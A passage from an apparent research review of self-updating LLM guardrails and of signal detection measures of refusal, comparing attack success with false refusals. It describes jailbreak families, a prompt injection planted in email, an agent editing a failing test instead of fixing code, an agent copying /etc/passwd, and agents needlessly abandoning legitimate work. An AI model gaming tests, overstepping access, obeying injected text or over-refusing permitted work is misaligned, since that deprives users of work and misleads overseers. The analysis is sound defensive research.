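4. The model answers under that decision. A firm refusal must open with a fixed apology and stay under 80 words.
5. A judge scores the answer for harm from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as a successful attack. The system then writes a new rule or revises an old one, unless the classifier had called the request benign.

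The defended model also acts as the classifier and the judge, so when that model is Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model makes all of these decisions. Hu and Hooi used GPT-4o-mini to score the final results.

### What the memory cannot learn

Harmless requests and safe answers leave the memory unchanged. If the model wrongly refuses a question about stopping a computer process, the judge gives the refusal a low score because it contains no harmful content, just as it would if the model refused to provide a bomb recipe. The system records whether the model refused, but no step checks whether the refusal was justified.

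A harmless conversation can still add a rule if the classifier wrongly detects a disguise and the judge then scores the harmless answer 7 or more. One such case is enough, because the system sets no minimum amount of evidence for a rule.

When matching rules conflict, a firm refusal overrides a soft one, and either overrides permission to answer. Hu and Hooi acknowledge that the system has no way to prune rules or resolve conflicts beyond this ordering. The model that writes the rules can revise an existing one, but it runs only after a successful attack, when the evidence favors a stricter rule. An overly broad rule produces refusals, which the judge counts as safe, so those refusals never trigger a revision. This is an example of the hot stove effect, although the system could easily have saved the refusals for someone to review.

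### Fewer successful attacks, more false refusals

Hu and Hooi used four published attack methods to disguise harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set of 520. They started each attack family with an empty memory, and their final scores include the attacks that succeeded early on, while the system was still learning. The table gives the percentage of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B that GPT-4o-mini judged successful. The fixed prompt simply tells the model to refuse harmful requests.

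| Attack family | No defence | Fixed safety prompt | Rule memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 14.6 | 10.7 | 3.5 |
| CodeChameleon | 57.0 | 57.0 | 1.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 27.0 | 25.4 | 1.1 |
| FlipAttack | 30.4 | 28.3 | 0.4 |

The model's score fell from 68.7% to 66.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 71.8% to 70.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Hu and Hooi take these small losses as evidence that the system preserves usefulness. But such tests can miss false refusals, as *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. Two jailbreak defences for these models refused under 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions on average, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

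Hu and Hooi report XSTest results for only one model, in their appendix. That model's refusals rose from 9 to 24 of the 250 harmless questions (3.6% to 9.6%). In the abstract, however, they write that the system "does not increase over-refusal as the memory grows".

The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a real effect would be weakest if all 9 original refusals had disappeared and 24 new ones had appeared. Even then, if each of those 33 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.4% of the time. The true number of affected answers may also be higher, because Hu and Hooi do not say whether they counted partial refusals. The Mistral model that Röttger and colleagues tested with a safety prompt partly refused nearly as many of these questions as it fully refused.

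The 15 extra refusals probably prevented very little harm. XSTest's questions are single plain sentences, and Qwen2.5-7B already refused every undisguised harmful request from AdvBench. The memory helps by stopping disguised requests, so in principle it could ignore plain questions and keep almost all of its benefit.

### Classifier error or accumulated rules?

Hu and Hooi attribute the extra refusals to the classifier, which they say mistakes phrases such as "execute a plan" and "kill a process" for attacks. They call this "a classifier-precision issue rather than a memory-accumulation effect". They also point out that a request the classifier labels benign cannot trigger a rule, however large the memory is.

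But a misreading has no such effect while the memory is empty. The classifier may label "kill a process" as an attack, but there is no rule to match, so the system allows the question. Once the memory contains rules, the same mistake can lead to a refusal. For a harmless question that the model would otherwise have answered, the chance of a refusal through this route is

$$P(\text{misread}) \times P(\text{rule matches} \mid \text{misread}) \times P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{rule matches}).$$

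When the memory is empty, the chance of a match is zero, so the product is zero. As an invented example, suppose the classifier misreads 12% of harmless questions, each misread question matches a rule, and half of the matches end in refusal. The memory would then add 6 percentage points of false refusals, even if the classifier had misread the same 12% from the start.

The matching step makes this combination more likely. A misread question can match a rule without resembling the attack that produced it, because the system falls back on the model's judgement of relevance and then on keywords. The keyword comparison can select a rule even if the model finds none relevant. The next call can still allow the question, but its instructions explain only when to refuse firmly or softly, not when to allow.

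The classifier's errors may depend on the memory. Its prompt lists the attack labels learned so far, so a larger memory gives it more labels that it could wrongly apply to a harmless question. Running the classifier on XSTest with an empty list and then with a full one would show whether this happens, and the test wouldn't require generating any answers.

A perfect classifier would stop harmless questions from triggering rules, so Hu and Hooi are right that improving the classifier would help. But their figures show that an empty memory also prevents these refusals. They are therefore wrong to call the problem classifier error "rather than" accumulation, because the two cause it together.

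According to the appendix, the instructions for the answering model include the current rule memory as well as the triggered rules. If that means every stored rule, the rules could also make the model more cautious about questions that the classifier correctly labels benign. The effect is probably weak, since the model often failed to refuse attacks in another experiment where Hu and Hooi simply added all the rules to its prompt. That experiment used attacks, though, so it doesn't show how the rules affect harmless questions.

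Hu and Hooi's explanation, that the classifier has trouble with words with two meanings, is also doubtful. Only 25 of the 250 questions belong to XSTest's homonym category, so this could account for the whole rise only if at least 15 of those 25 were new refusals. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, even the most cautious model, Llama 2 with its original system prompt, fully refused only 7 of the 25. The Mistral model with the safety prompt fully refused 24 questions, the same number as Qwen2.5-7B with a full memory, but only 2 of Mistral's 24 were from the homonym category. Most of the others concerned discrimination, or violence in safe settings such as games and films. A breakdown of refusals by category would be the easiest way to check the explanation, but Hu and Hooi do not give one.

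### How the design limits the rules

Writing rules about the disguise should keep many harmless requests from being blocked. A rule against "dangerous drugs" might block a plain question about medicines, but a rule against nested role-play has no obvious bearing on it. The published rule is even narrower, applying only when the role-play is used to seek harmful instructions. The system also discards near-duplicate rules and keeps at most four per label, although the number of labels can keep growing.

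The memory also tends to stop growing once it blocks most attacks. On a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after the first batch of 20 attacks in each family. After that, new rules would come mainly from attacks that use new kinds of disguise.

But a rule about form applies to every topic, so it can catch harmless requests that share the form. Novelists write stories within stories, teachers set cipher puzzles, and programmers ask for help with code that decodes text. These requests are much closer to the learned rules than "kill a process" is, and XSTest, MMLU and GSM8K contain hardly any like them. The system will let most of them through if the classifier and the refusal decision work well, but Hu and Hooi did not test this. The 9.6% therefore cannot be taken as an upper limit on false refusals for requests this close to the rules.

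### What happens when the memory includes harmless examples

Hu and Hooi never ran a version that learned from harmless requests, so their experiment cannot show how much of the rise comes from one-sided feedback. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with a similar system. Its guardrail, built on the open model Qwen3-8B, also organises its memory by the method of attack. In the full version, each entry describes when to block a request and which similar requests to allow. The system writes each entry from a harmful request and a harmless counterpart, and can revise or delete an entry that causes a false refusal.

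They added these features one at a time. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got through and the percentage of harmless requests that the guardrail refused, averaged over seven test conditions. HarmBench contains requests to a chatbot, and AgentHarm contains tasks for an AI agent that uses tools.

| Memory | HarmBench: harmful allowed | HarmBench: harmless refused | AgentHarm: harmful allowed | AgentHarm: harmless refused |
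|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Blocking conditions only | 15.5 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| Space for exceptions added | 13.7 | 12.2 | 20.8 | 29.3 |
| Harmless counterparts added | 13.2 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 13.2 |

The one-sided memory roughly tripled false refusals on HarmBench and nearly doubled them on AgentHarm. The harmless HarmBench prompts mostly looked harmless, and annotators gave a sample of them an average of 1.23 on a 1-to-5 scale of how harmful they looked. Giving the rule writer a place to list exceptions made little difference until it also had harmless examples to base them on. With those examples, false refusals fell slightly below the level with no memory, and the guardrail kept most of its protection.

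*SafeHarbor* (2026) reports a similar result for a guardrail that protects agents, this time with Qwen2.5-7B. Without the rules that describe harmless requests, the guardrail refused 25.0% of harmless requests instead of 9.1%. It also refused more of the harmful ones, 94.3% instead of 89.2%.

On XSTest, the memory in *Membrane* reduced false refusals from 16.0% to 9.1%, while the guardrail blocked about as many harmful questions as before. A rule memory therefore does not have to make a system more restrictive. But harmless examples did not always keep false refusals from rising. When Choi and colleagues started with a smaller memory and let it learn from a stream of unfamiliar attacks, false refusals rose in 11 of 12 streams. The largest rise was from 5.1% to 17.0%, in a stream where the share of harmful tasks that got through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%.

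These results suggest that one-sided feedback probably contributed to the rise that Hu and Hooi measured, but they do not show how much. Hu and Hooi's classifier keeps most harmless requests away from the rules, a safeguard that the one-sided version of *Membrane* lacks. A more direct test would be to add harmless examples to Hu and Hooi's memory and change nothing else.

### One model and two measurements

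Hu and Hooi also applied their defence to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3 Flash, but they report XSTest results only for Qwen2.5-7B, and those results may not carry over to other models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 jailbreak defences on six open models and found that false refusals depended strongly on both the defence and the model. One defence made Google's Gemma fully refuse more than half of XSTest's harmless questions. A stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B might classify questions better and avoid most of the added refusals, while a model more prone to refusing might do worse. Hu and Hooi also give no XSTest scores for the competing defences, so readers can't compare how many false refusals each one causes for the protection it provides.

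Two measurements also don't show how refusals rose between them. Most of the increase may have come with the first few rules, since a misread question can match even a single rule. If refusals then stayed level through the remaining attack families, the abstract's statement would be roughly true of all but the earliest growth. Alternatively, each family may have added a few refusals, and the total would still be rising. Testing the 250 questions after each of the first three families would have given three more data points with little extra work.

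A longer curve would show whether refusals level off. If only misread questions can trigger rules, the memory cannot add more false refusals than the classifier's errors allow. If the classifier misreads 7% of harmless questions, the observed rise of 6 points is close to the maximum, and hundreds more rules would add few false refusals. If it misreads 30%, or misreads more as the list of labels grows, false refusals could rise much further. Hu and Hooi report neither the classifier's error rate nor the final number of rules in the memory.

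In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) plotted a curve of this kind for five defences that adapt to newly observed jailbreaks. They measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT, as the number of observed attacks increased. All five defences refused more than the original system, but the curves had different shapes. A retrained guardrail gave the strongest protection and added the fewest refusals. Peng and colleagues had trained it on harmless requests as well as attacks, and had set its blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate where it started.

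Tracking attack success and refusals as the memory grows in Hu and Hooi's system would require a steady supply of new disguises, because the memory stops growing when attacks stop succeeding. It would also require several runs with the attacks in different orders, since the first successful attack in a family determines what the first rule looks like. At each point, researchers could measure attack success alongside refusals of plain questions and of harmless stories, puzzles and code. If refusals kept rising after attack success had levelled off, the later rules would be making the system more restrictive without protecting it further.

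## Rules that agents derive from incidents and attacks

When a chatbot wrongly refuses a request, the user loses one answer, but a wrong block can stop an AI agent's whole task, because the agent works through a series of actions such as running commands or editing files. AIR and AgentGuard both write rules for agents from past failures, and both made those failures much rarer. However, AgentGuard's rules also led a coding agent to abandon legitimate work in 19.3% of test runs, which it never did without them. AIR's tests leave unclear how much harmless work its rules block. In contrast, SecureCAI, an assistant for security analysts that learns new principles from attacks, became more accurate on harmless tasks.

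### What a wrong block costs an agent

A user whose question a chatbot refuses can rephrase it or look elsewhere. An agent may be forty steps into a job when a guardrail stops it, possibly with nobody watching, and the remaining steps often depend on the blocked one. Longer tasks also give the guardrail more chances to err. If it wrongly blocks a share $p$ of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless task of $n$ actions meets at least one wrong block is

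$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. At that rate, about a third of 100-action tasks would include at least one wrong block, though the real share is probably lower because errors are likely to cluster in certain kinds of task. The classifier starts with a quick filter that leans towards blocking. On its own, this filter would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, enough to interrupt 83% of 20-action tasks. A slower check reverses most of these mistakes but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had blocked. In a set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

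The damage from a wrong block also depends on what happens next. Anthropic notes that even a 0.4% false-positive rate would be a serious problem if every wrong block ended the session. Claude Code tells the agent why it blocked the action and lets it try another route, so a wrong block usually leads to one retry. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code returns the decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends.

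*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how six guardrails affect whole tasks carried out by an agent that controls a simulated household robot. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 64.77% of safe tasks. AgentSpec, which uses rules that developers write by hand, wrongly stopped 3.36% of safe tasks, and completion fell only slightly, to 63.76%. RoboSafe, in which a language model writes the safety conditions, stopped 91% of safe tasks, and completion fell to 11.33%.

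Under attack, the agent caused the harmful outcome in 5.75% of cases with RoboSafe, 35.55% with AgentSpec and 47.74% with neither guardrail. The two guardrails differ in too many ways to attribute the false alarms to machine-written conditions alone. The original experiments in *RoboSafe* (2025) started the guardrail with eight recorded safety experiences, so it had little to learn from.

A guardrail can check every action without visibly reducing the share of tasks an agent completes. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), checks before each action had a false-positive rate of 2.2%, but the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with them and 70.2% without. Task completion is therefore worth measuring separately from the false-positive rate.

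Agents are also given tasks that are only partly harmful. Suppose a user wants a summary of the day's email, and one message contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the summary. A guardrail that can only allow or block the whole task has to block the summary to stop the attack. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, using attacks planted in the material that agents read. An agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 88.7% of the attacks when it had no guardrail. ToolSafe, an earlier guardrail that rates each action and adds only a generic hint when it flags one, cut that to 4.7%, but the agent then finished only 10.2% of the users' own tasks.

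Sun and colleagues' guardrail, TRIAD, can also give the agent feedback on which part of its plan to change. With TRIAD, 6.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent finished 81.3% of the users' tasks. Sun and colleagues trained TRIAD on harmless tasks as well as attacks, so the feedback may not fully explain these results.

### AIR: one incident, one rule

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applies a routine from computer security to agents, in which a team contains an incident, repairs the damage and then prevents a repeat. Developers write the initial incident rules, each of which specifies the tool that triggers it, a condition to check and a remedy. After every action, the agent checks the relevant rules against the current state of its files, browser or simulated room. If it finds an incident, it limits the damage, restores what it can and ends the original task.

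The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 in these experiments, then writes a guardrail rule based on its plan, the action it took, the resulting state and the condition that the incident met. In later tasks, AIR compares each new plan with the stored rules and blocks the action if a rule matches. The feedback is one-sided because only an incident can add or change a rule.

In the published example, a user asks a coding agent to organise a project directory and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies `/etc/passwd`, a Linux file that lists user accounts, into a temporary folder in the project. The copy matches an incident rule with the condition "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory". The agent deletes the copy and writes a new rule, which blocks an action if the "plan suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders".

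The original copy was an incident because the file was sensitive and the destination was unprotected, but the new rule includes neither condition. Suppose a user has damaged the settings file for their command line and asks the agent to restore the default. On many Linux systems, the default is in `/etc/skel`, a directory of files meant to be copied into users' home folders. The agent's plan would copy the file from a system directory into a user-level folder, so the rule, read literally, blocks it even though the file contains nothing secret.

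This kind of mistake is common among agent guardrails. *StepGuard* (2026) manually reviewed one guardrail's 307 false positives and attributed 43.6% of them to harmless uses of sensitive tools.

The copying rule may be too restrictive for harmless files in system directories, such as the ones in `/etc/skel`. Xiao and colleagues say that the rule avoids being overly restrictive because the agent can still copy non-sensitive project files. It can, but project files are not in system directories, so the rule was never likely to affect them.

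The rule is also too narrow. If the agent copied a private key from the user's home folder into a public web directory, the rule would not match because the key didn't come from a system directory, even though the copy would fit the original incident exactly. The agent based the rule on the direction of the copy, a feature of this particular case, instead of the reason for the harm, which was a secret in an exposed place. A record of harmless plans that the rule had blocked, like the false alarms in *AutoSpec* (2026), could be used to restore the missing conditions.

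One printed rule can't show how broad AIR's rules usually are. GPT-5 also interprets the rules when it checks a plan and may let the settings file through, but the rule itself contains no exception.

### Three rounds of incidents

To test whether the rules prevent repeat incidents, Xiao and colleagues ran the same risky tasks three times. The agents had no guardrail rules in the first round. They began the second with the rules derived from the first, and after each new incident they could add a rule or refine an old one. The table gives the number of incidents in each round.

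| Agent | Tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The incident rate fell from 54% to zero for the coding agent, from 67% to 2% for the household robot, and from 16% to zero for the browser agent. The number of rules did not grow in the third round. Similarly, the memory that Hu and Hooi describe stops growing once attacks stop succeeding.

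Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rules generalise beyond individual tasks. The small number of rules gives this some support, since the coding agent's 9 rules dealt with about 60 incidents. But the agents faced the same tasks in every round, so nearly every rule was tested on the task that had produced it. All the tasks were also risky, and a rule that blocked every plan would have brought incidents to zero by the second round.

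There may be few rules because the risks were similar, because the rules were broad, or both. Xiao and colleagues found that the coding tasks within a risk category were so alike that one incident rule per category was enough. But a random sample of 100 tasks would normally include most of the 25 categories, so having only 9 guardrail rules suggests that some of them covered several categories. The browser agent needed 6 rules for 9 incidents, so its rules were probably narrower.

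### AIR's false alarms

Xiao and colleagues also tested AIR on 50 harmless household tasks from SafeAgentBench, the source of the risky ones. They chose tasks that closely resemble dangerous ones. In one pair, the dangerous task is to put a fork in the microwave and the safe task is to put in a potato. AIR flagged none of the 50 as incidents, and the agent completed 45. AIR also flagged none of 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent completed only 8 of them. Xiao and colleagues attribute the 27 failures to the agent's trouble with complicated web pages.

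This is good evidence about the incident rules that developers wrote by hand. The test is demanding because it uses close counterparts, and zero false alarms in 50 tasks would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 6%. The browser result is weaker evidence, because an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the step that would have set off an alarm.

The evidence on the agent-written rules is much less clear. The published count of zero covers tasks "mistakenly flagged as incidents", and AIR looks for incidents after an action, whereas a guardrail rule blocks a plan beforehand. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether the agents had any guardrail rules loaded during these tests. If they had the full set, zero would be an impressive result, since Wang and colleagues drew their safe tasks from the same benchmark and RoboSafe stopped 91% of them. If they had none, nobody has measured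 the false alarms of the 9, 11 and 6 final rules. The coding agent, whose copying rule is the only published guardrail rule, was not tested on any safe tasks.

In a separate experiment, GPT-5 wrote the incident rules too, using descriptions of the agent and examples of risky tasks. Some of its rules were too specific. For example, a rule about putting a metal fork in the microwave would not cover other metal objects. Others were too general, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", and Xiao and colleagues say that these increase false positives. They recommend that people check the rules, and say that poor configuration could cause over-restriction.

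Even correct checks take time. With AIR, the average safe household task took 39.6 seconds instead of 27.4, and the average safe browser task took 90.6 seconds instead of 64.8.

### AgentGuard: rules with exceptions

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2027) also derive rules from failures, but each rule has a place for exceptions. The failures come from *ABTest*, in which Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) built 647 test cases from 400 problems that users had reported with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They ran the agents on these cases and confirmed 642 new failures by hand. In one of the original reports, an agent that was supposed to move some files said it had lost them.

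The 642 failures cover 382 tasks. Dai and Wang used 461 failure records from 282 tasks to write rules and kept the other 100 tasks for testing. Each record yields one finding, which gives the situation, the bad action, its result and the evidence for it. AgentGuard turns the finding into a rule with five fields. In the main published example, an agent that is supposed to fix a bug changes the test that exposes the bug instead. In outline, the resulting rule is:

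- **When:** the task calls for a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug.
- **Do not:** change the test to get past the failure.
- **Unless:** the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- **Instead:** fix the code and run the test again.
- **Apply at:** changes to the project and validation.

"Do not change tests" would also have prevented the failure, but it would have blocked a developer who wanted a faulty test corrected. The precondition limits the narrower rule to one situation, and the exception permits the same action when the user has asked for it. The rule also needs an alternative, because an agent that knows only what it may not do can easily stop working on the task.

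AIR's copying rule would look quite different in this form. A hypothetical version could apply when a plan copies a file from outside the project, and forbid copying files that contain credentials or account details into a folder that other people can read. It could allow an exception if the user names both the file and the destination, and otherwise require the agent to put only the settings it needs in the report. The agent could then copy the default settings file from `/etc/skel` but not the private key.

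AgentGuard merges the 461 findings into 15 rules. It merges a specific rule into a general one only if the general rule restricts no additional legitimate behaviour, and it keeps any exceptions. It sorts the rules into five groups by type of action, and the agent loads only those that seem relevant to its current instruction. The rules are instructions in the agent's context, so the agent can still take a forbidden action.

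All 461 findings describe something an agent should not have done, and none involves an agent giving up on harmless work. Dai and Wang require that rules not interfere with legitimate work, but the rule writer has to judge whether a rule will interfere without seeing any cases where one did. In *Membrane*, space for exceptions helped little without harmless examples.

### Safer runs and abandoned work

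Each of the 100 test tasks contains several steps of legitimate work and one step injected to cause trouble. The injected step may be an unsafe request, an ambiguous instruction or a reference to a file or command that doesn't exist. Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, three times on each task without the rules and three times with them. Three reviewers then judged the 600 runs.

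| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormal action, such as an unauthorised change | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Injected step handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Success on every count | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The overall success rate rose by 13.3 percentage points (p = 0.002). The rules therefore did more good than harm on these tasks, even though a safe run did not count as a success if the agent abandoned the rest of the job.

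The fall in completed legitimate work was not statistically significant, and Dai and Wang conclude that the rules preserve harmless behaviour. However, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the data do not exclude a substantial loss. Needless refusals clearly rose, with an interval from 12.7 to 26.7 points. They occurred in 58 runs, but only 21 fewer runs completed all legitimate work. Presumably many of the 58 would have failed to finish the work anyway, or the rules helped the agent finish in other runs.

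The reviewers also judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 runs that used them. The rules improved safety in 129 runs, reduced it in 7 and prevented some legitimate work in 55. Work was lost in 29 of the runs with improved safety and 1 of the runs with reduced safety. Another 139 runs showed no effect. By the weighing of errors described earlier, the rules are worthwhile on these tasks if one abnormal run is at least about 0.45 times (55/122) as bad as one run with lost work. Most developers would accept that if the abnormal run deleted a database, but perhaps not if it only left an untidy extra file.

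That ratio applies only to tasks with an injected step. All 100 test tasks had also produced at least one confirmed failure before, so they are more dangerous than ordinary programming. On everyday tasks the rules would prevent fewer failures, but they might also cause fewer needless refusals, because much of the lost work seems to have occurred when the agent correctly stopped at a problem and then failed to carry on with the rest of the task. Dai and Wang did not test any tasks without an injected step, so the ratio for ordinary work is unknown.

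The rules for understanding a project and for reporting results had the most adverse effects. They include instructions to verify exact file paths and to report only traceable facts. An agent that takes such advice too far may stop whenever it can't confirm something, which would fit the pattern of abandoned work.

The exact figures may be unreliable for two reasons. The reviewers could see which runs had used the rules, because the rules appear in the run records, and this may have influenced judgements such as whether a refusal was needless. The three reviewers agreed closely, but that does not rule out a shared bias, since they all had the same information. The test tasks also came from the same generator as the tasks from which the rules were derived, and every run used the same code repository, so the rules might prevent fewer failures on unfamiliar projects.

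The experiment also doesn't show how much the exceptions helped. Testing that would require running the same tasks with the 15 rules stripped of their "unless" and "instead" fields. The 19.3% rate was measured with the exceptions in place, and cruder rules might well have done worse.

### SecureCAI: higher accuracy on harmless work

In *SecureCAI*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report no loss on harmless tasks for a system that helps security analysts examine logs, suspicious emails and malicious software. Attackers can hide instructions to the model in this material, such as an order in a log to report no anomalies. Ali and colleagues train a model to follow five initial principles written for this work. When a red-team attack succeeds, another model proposes new or revised principles. Ali and colleagues test these on held-back attacks, but describe no test on harmless requests before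 a principle takes effect.

Average accuracy on 15,000 harmless samples rose from 91.5% for the original model to 95.1% for the full system, even though this one-sided feedback might be expected to cause more refusals. The success rate of attacks fell from 80.4% to 4.3%. Without the step that evolves the principles, accuracy was 94.8% and attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time. The new principles therefore halved the number of successful attacks, and accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher with them.

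A model can refuse more often and still score higher on accuracy if its remaining answers improve enough. Accuracy can still reveal wrong blocks when there are many of them. One of the alternative defences, a filter that screens out suspicious inputs, lowered accuracy to 75.0%, which Ali and colleagues attribute to blocked legitimate material. The new principles evidently did not cause wrong blocks on that scale, but a small rise in refusals could go unnoticed in the average, particularly if it affected requests unlike those in the test.

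Ali and colleagues credit the higher accuracy to a part of the training objective that rewards good performance on security tasks. This is plausible, but they never test it by removing that part, although they remove six others, or combinations of them, in turn. The reward would be a form of feedback about harmless work, though it goes to the model being trained rather than the one that writes the principles.

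Ali and colleagues document their experiment too poorly for the result to be more than weak evidence. They do not name the model they trained. They give 51,750 as both the number of training pairs and the number of attack samples in the test, so the model may have trained on the attacks it was tested against. They also print none of the principles the system wrote, so readers cannot judge whether those were broad or narrow. One of the five original principles is broad. It tells the model to refuse to reconstruct malicious code even for defensive exercises, which are a normal part of a security team's work.

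## Experiments on whether safety instructions improve judgement or only increase refusal

A safety rule can stop more attacks by helping a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just by making it refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately. In a study of 13 models, system prompts mainly made the models more likely to refuse and did little to improve their judgement. Training on refusals can have the same effect, depending largely on how the refusals are worded and whether the training includes harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

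### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and the model refuses when that evidence passes a threshold. Harmful requests usually produce more evidence than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so it measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A lower criterion means the model refuses more readily.

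Both can be calculated from the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $H$, and the false-refusal rate, $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.977) \approx 2$.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Its $d'$ is about 1 − (−1) = 2 and its criterion is 0. After developers add some rules, it refuses 97.7% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones. Its $d'$ is still about 2, but its criterion has fallen to about −1. Feedback that counts only harmful compliance would show a large improvement, with the rate falling from 16% to 2.3%, although the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the false-refusal rate had stayed at 16%, $d'$ would have risen to about 3.

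A lower criterion may still be right if harmful answers do enough damage, but while $d'$ stays the same, a model can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show why a single accuracy score can hide whether a model acts too often or too rarely. Two models were about equally accurate (65% and 64%) at deciding whether a request called for a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most requests, including many that didn't need it, so they needed opposite corrections. When the researchers made other models more likely to act, accuracy generally rose for those that had acted too rarely and fell or stayed about the same for those that had acted too often.

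The formulas assume that the evidence for both kinds of request is normally distributed with equal variance, which may not be true of language models. The values they produce also depend on how difficult the test requests are, as refusal rates do.

### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used this method to test system prompts. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority:

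- answer directly
- refuse harmful requests
- ask about unclear intentions
- answer only with enough evidence
- put higher-priority instructions first
- treat quoted text as information and not as instructions
- offer safe alternatives
- analyse harmful text without acting on it

Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit prompts specified when it applied, and the third level usually added instructions for uncertain or exceptional cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts across all families.

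Ten open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters responded to 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. Because of the cost, three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each responded to only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. A small language model classified the responses without seeing the requests or the prompts.

The table gives each effect's size as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after excluding the variation due to the other factors. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on two subsets because the models had not all answered the same requests.

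| Models and requests | Prompt family: $d'$ | Prompt family: criterion | Clarity: $d'$ | Clarity: criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all their requests | 0.080 | 0.286 | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| 10 open models, 850 requests | 0.063 | 0.360 | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| All 13 models, same 28 requests | 0.060 | 0.215 | 0.013 | 0.098 |

The prompts affected the criterion much more than $d'$ in all three analyses. Every model refused more readily with the "refuse" prompts, where the criterion averaged 0.302, than with the "answer" prompts, where it averaged 0.553. At these criteria, a model with a $d'$ of 2.4 would refuse about 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones with the "refuse" prompts, compared with about 74% and 4% with the "answer" prompts. The choice of model affected both measures far more than the prompt did.

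Clearer prompts also made models readier to refuse. The average criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with the third level, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The cause may be the extra mentions of refusal rather than clarity itself. Most third-level prompts specify when the model should refuse or decline, even in families about answering or asking questions, while none of the vague prompts contains the word "refuse".

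Prompt family had a small effect on $d'$, which averaged 2.46 for the "answer" prompts, 2.28 for those about unclear intentions and 2.25 for those about evidence. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which counts anything other than a refusal as a failure to refuse. If a model responds to a harmful request by asking about the user's intentions, its $d'$ falls even though it has given no harmful help. The prompts about unclear intentions increased such questions from 32% to 47% of all responses.

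A human rater checked 105 responses from the three commercial models and agreed with 69% of the classifier's final labels. Most disagreements were over whether a response offered a safe alternative. Of the 21 responses the rater labelled as refusals, the classifier labelled 18 the same way. The main result depends on recognising refusals, so it is more reliable than the overall agreement suggests.

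Other measurements show a similar pattern. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised one model's refusal rate on XSTest from 59.0% to 78.5% for dangerous prompts and from 13.2% to 24.0% for harmless ones. By the formulas above, $d'$ rose from about 1.3 to only 1.5, a change within the margin of error for so few prompts, while the criterion fell from 0.44 to −0.04. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a safety prompt against attacks that scatter the parts of a harmful request through a long text. The prompt made all three models safer, but GPT-5.2's false refusals of sensitive questions rose from 2.3% to 13.3%.

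### When principles improve judgement

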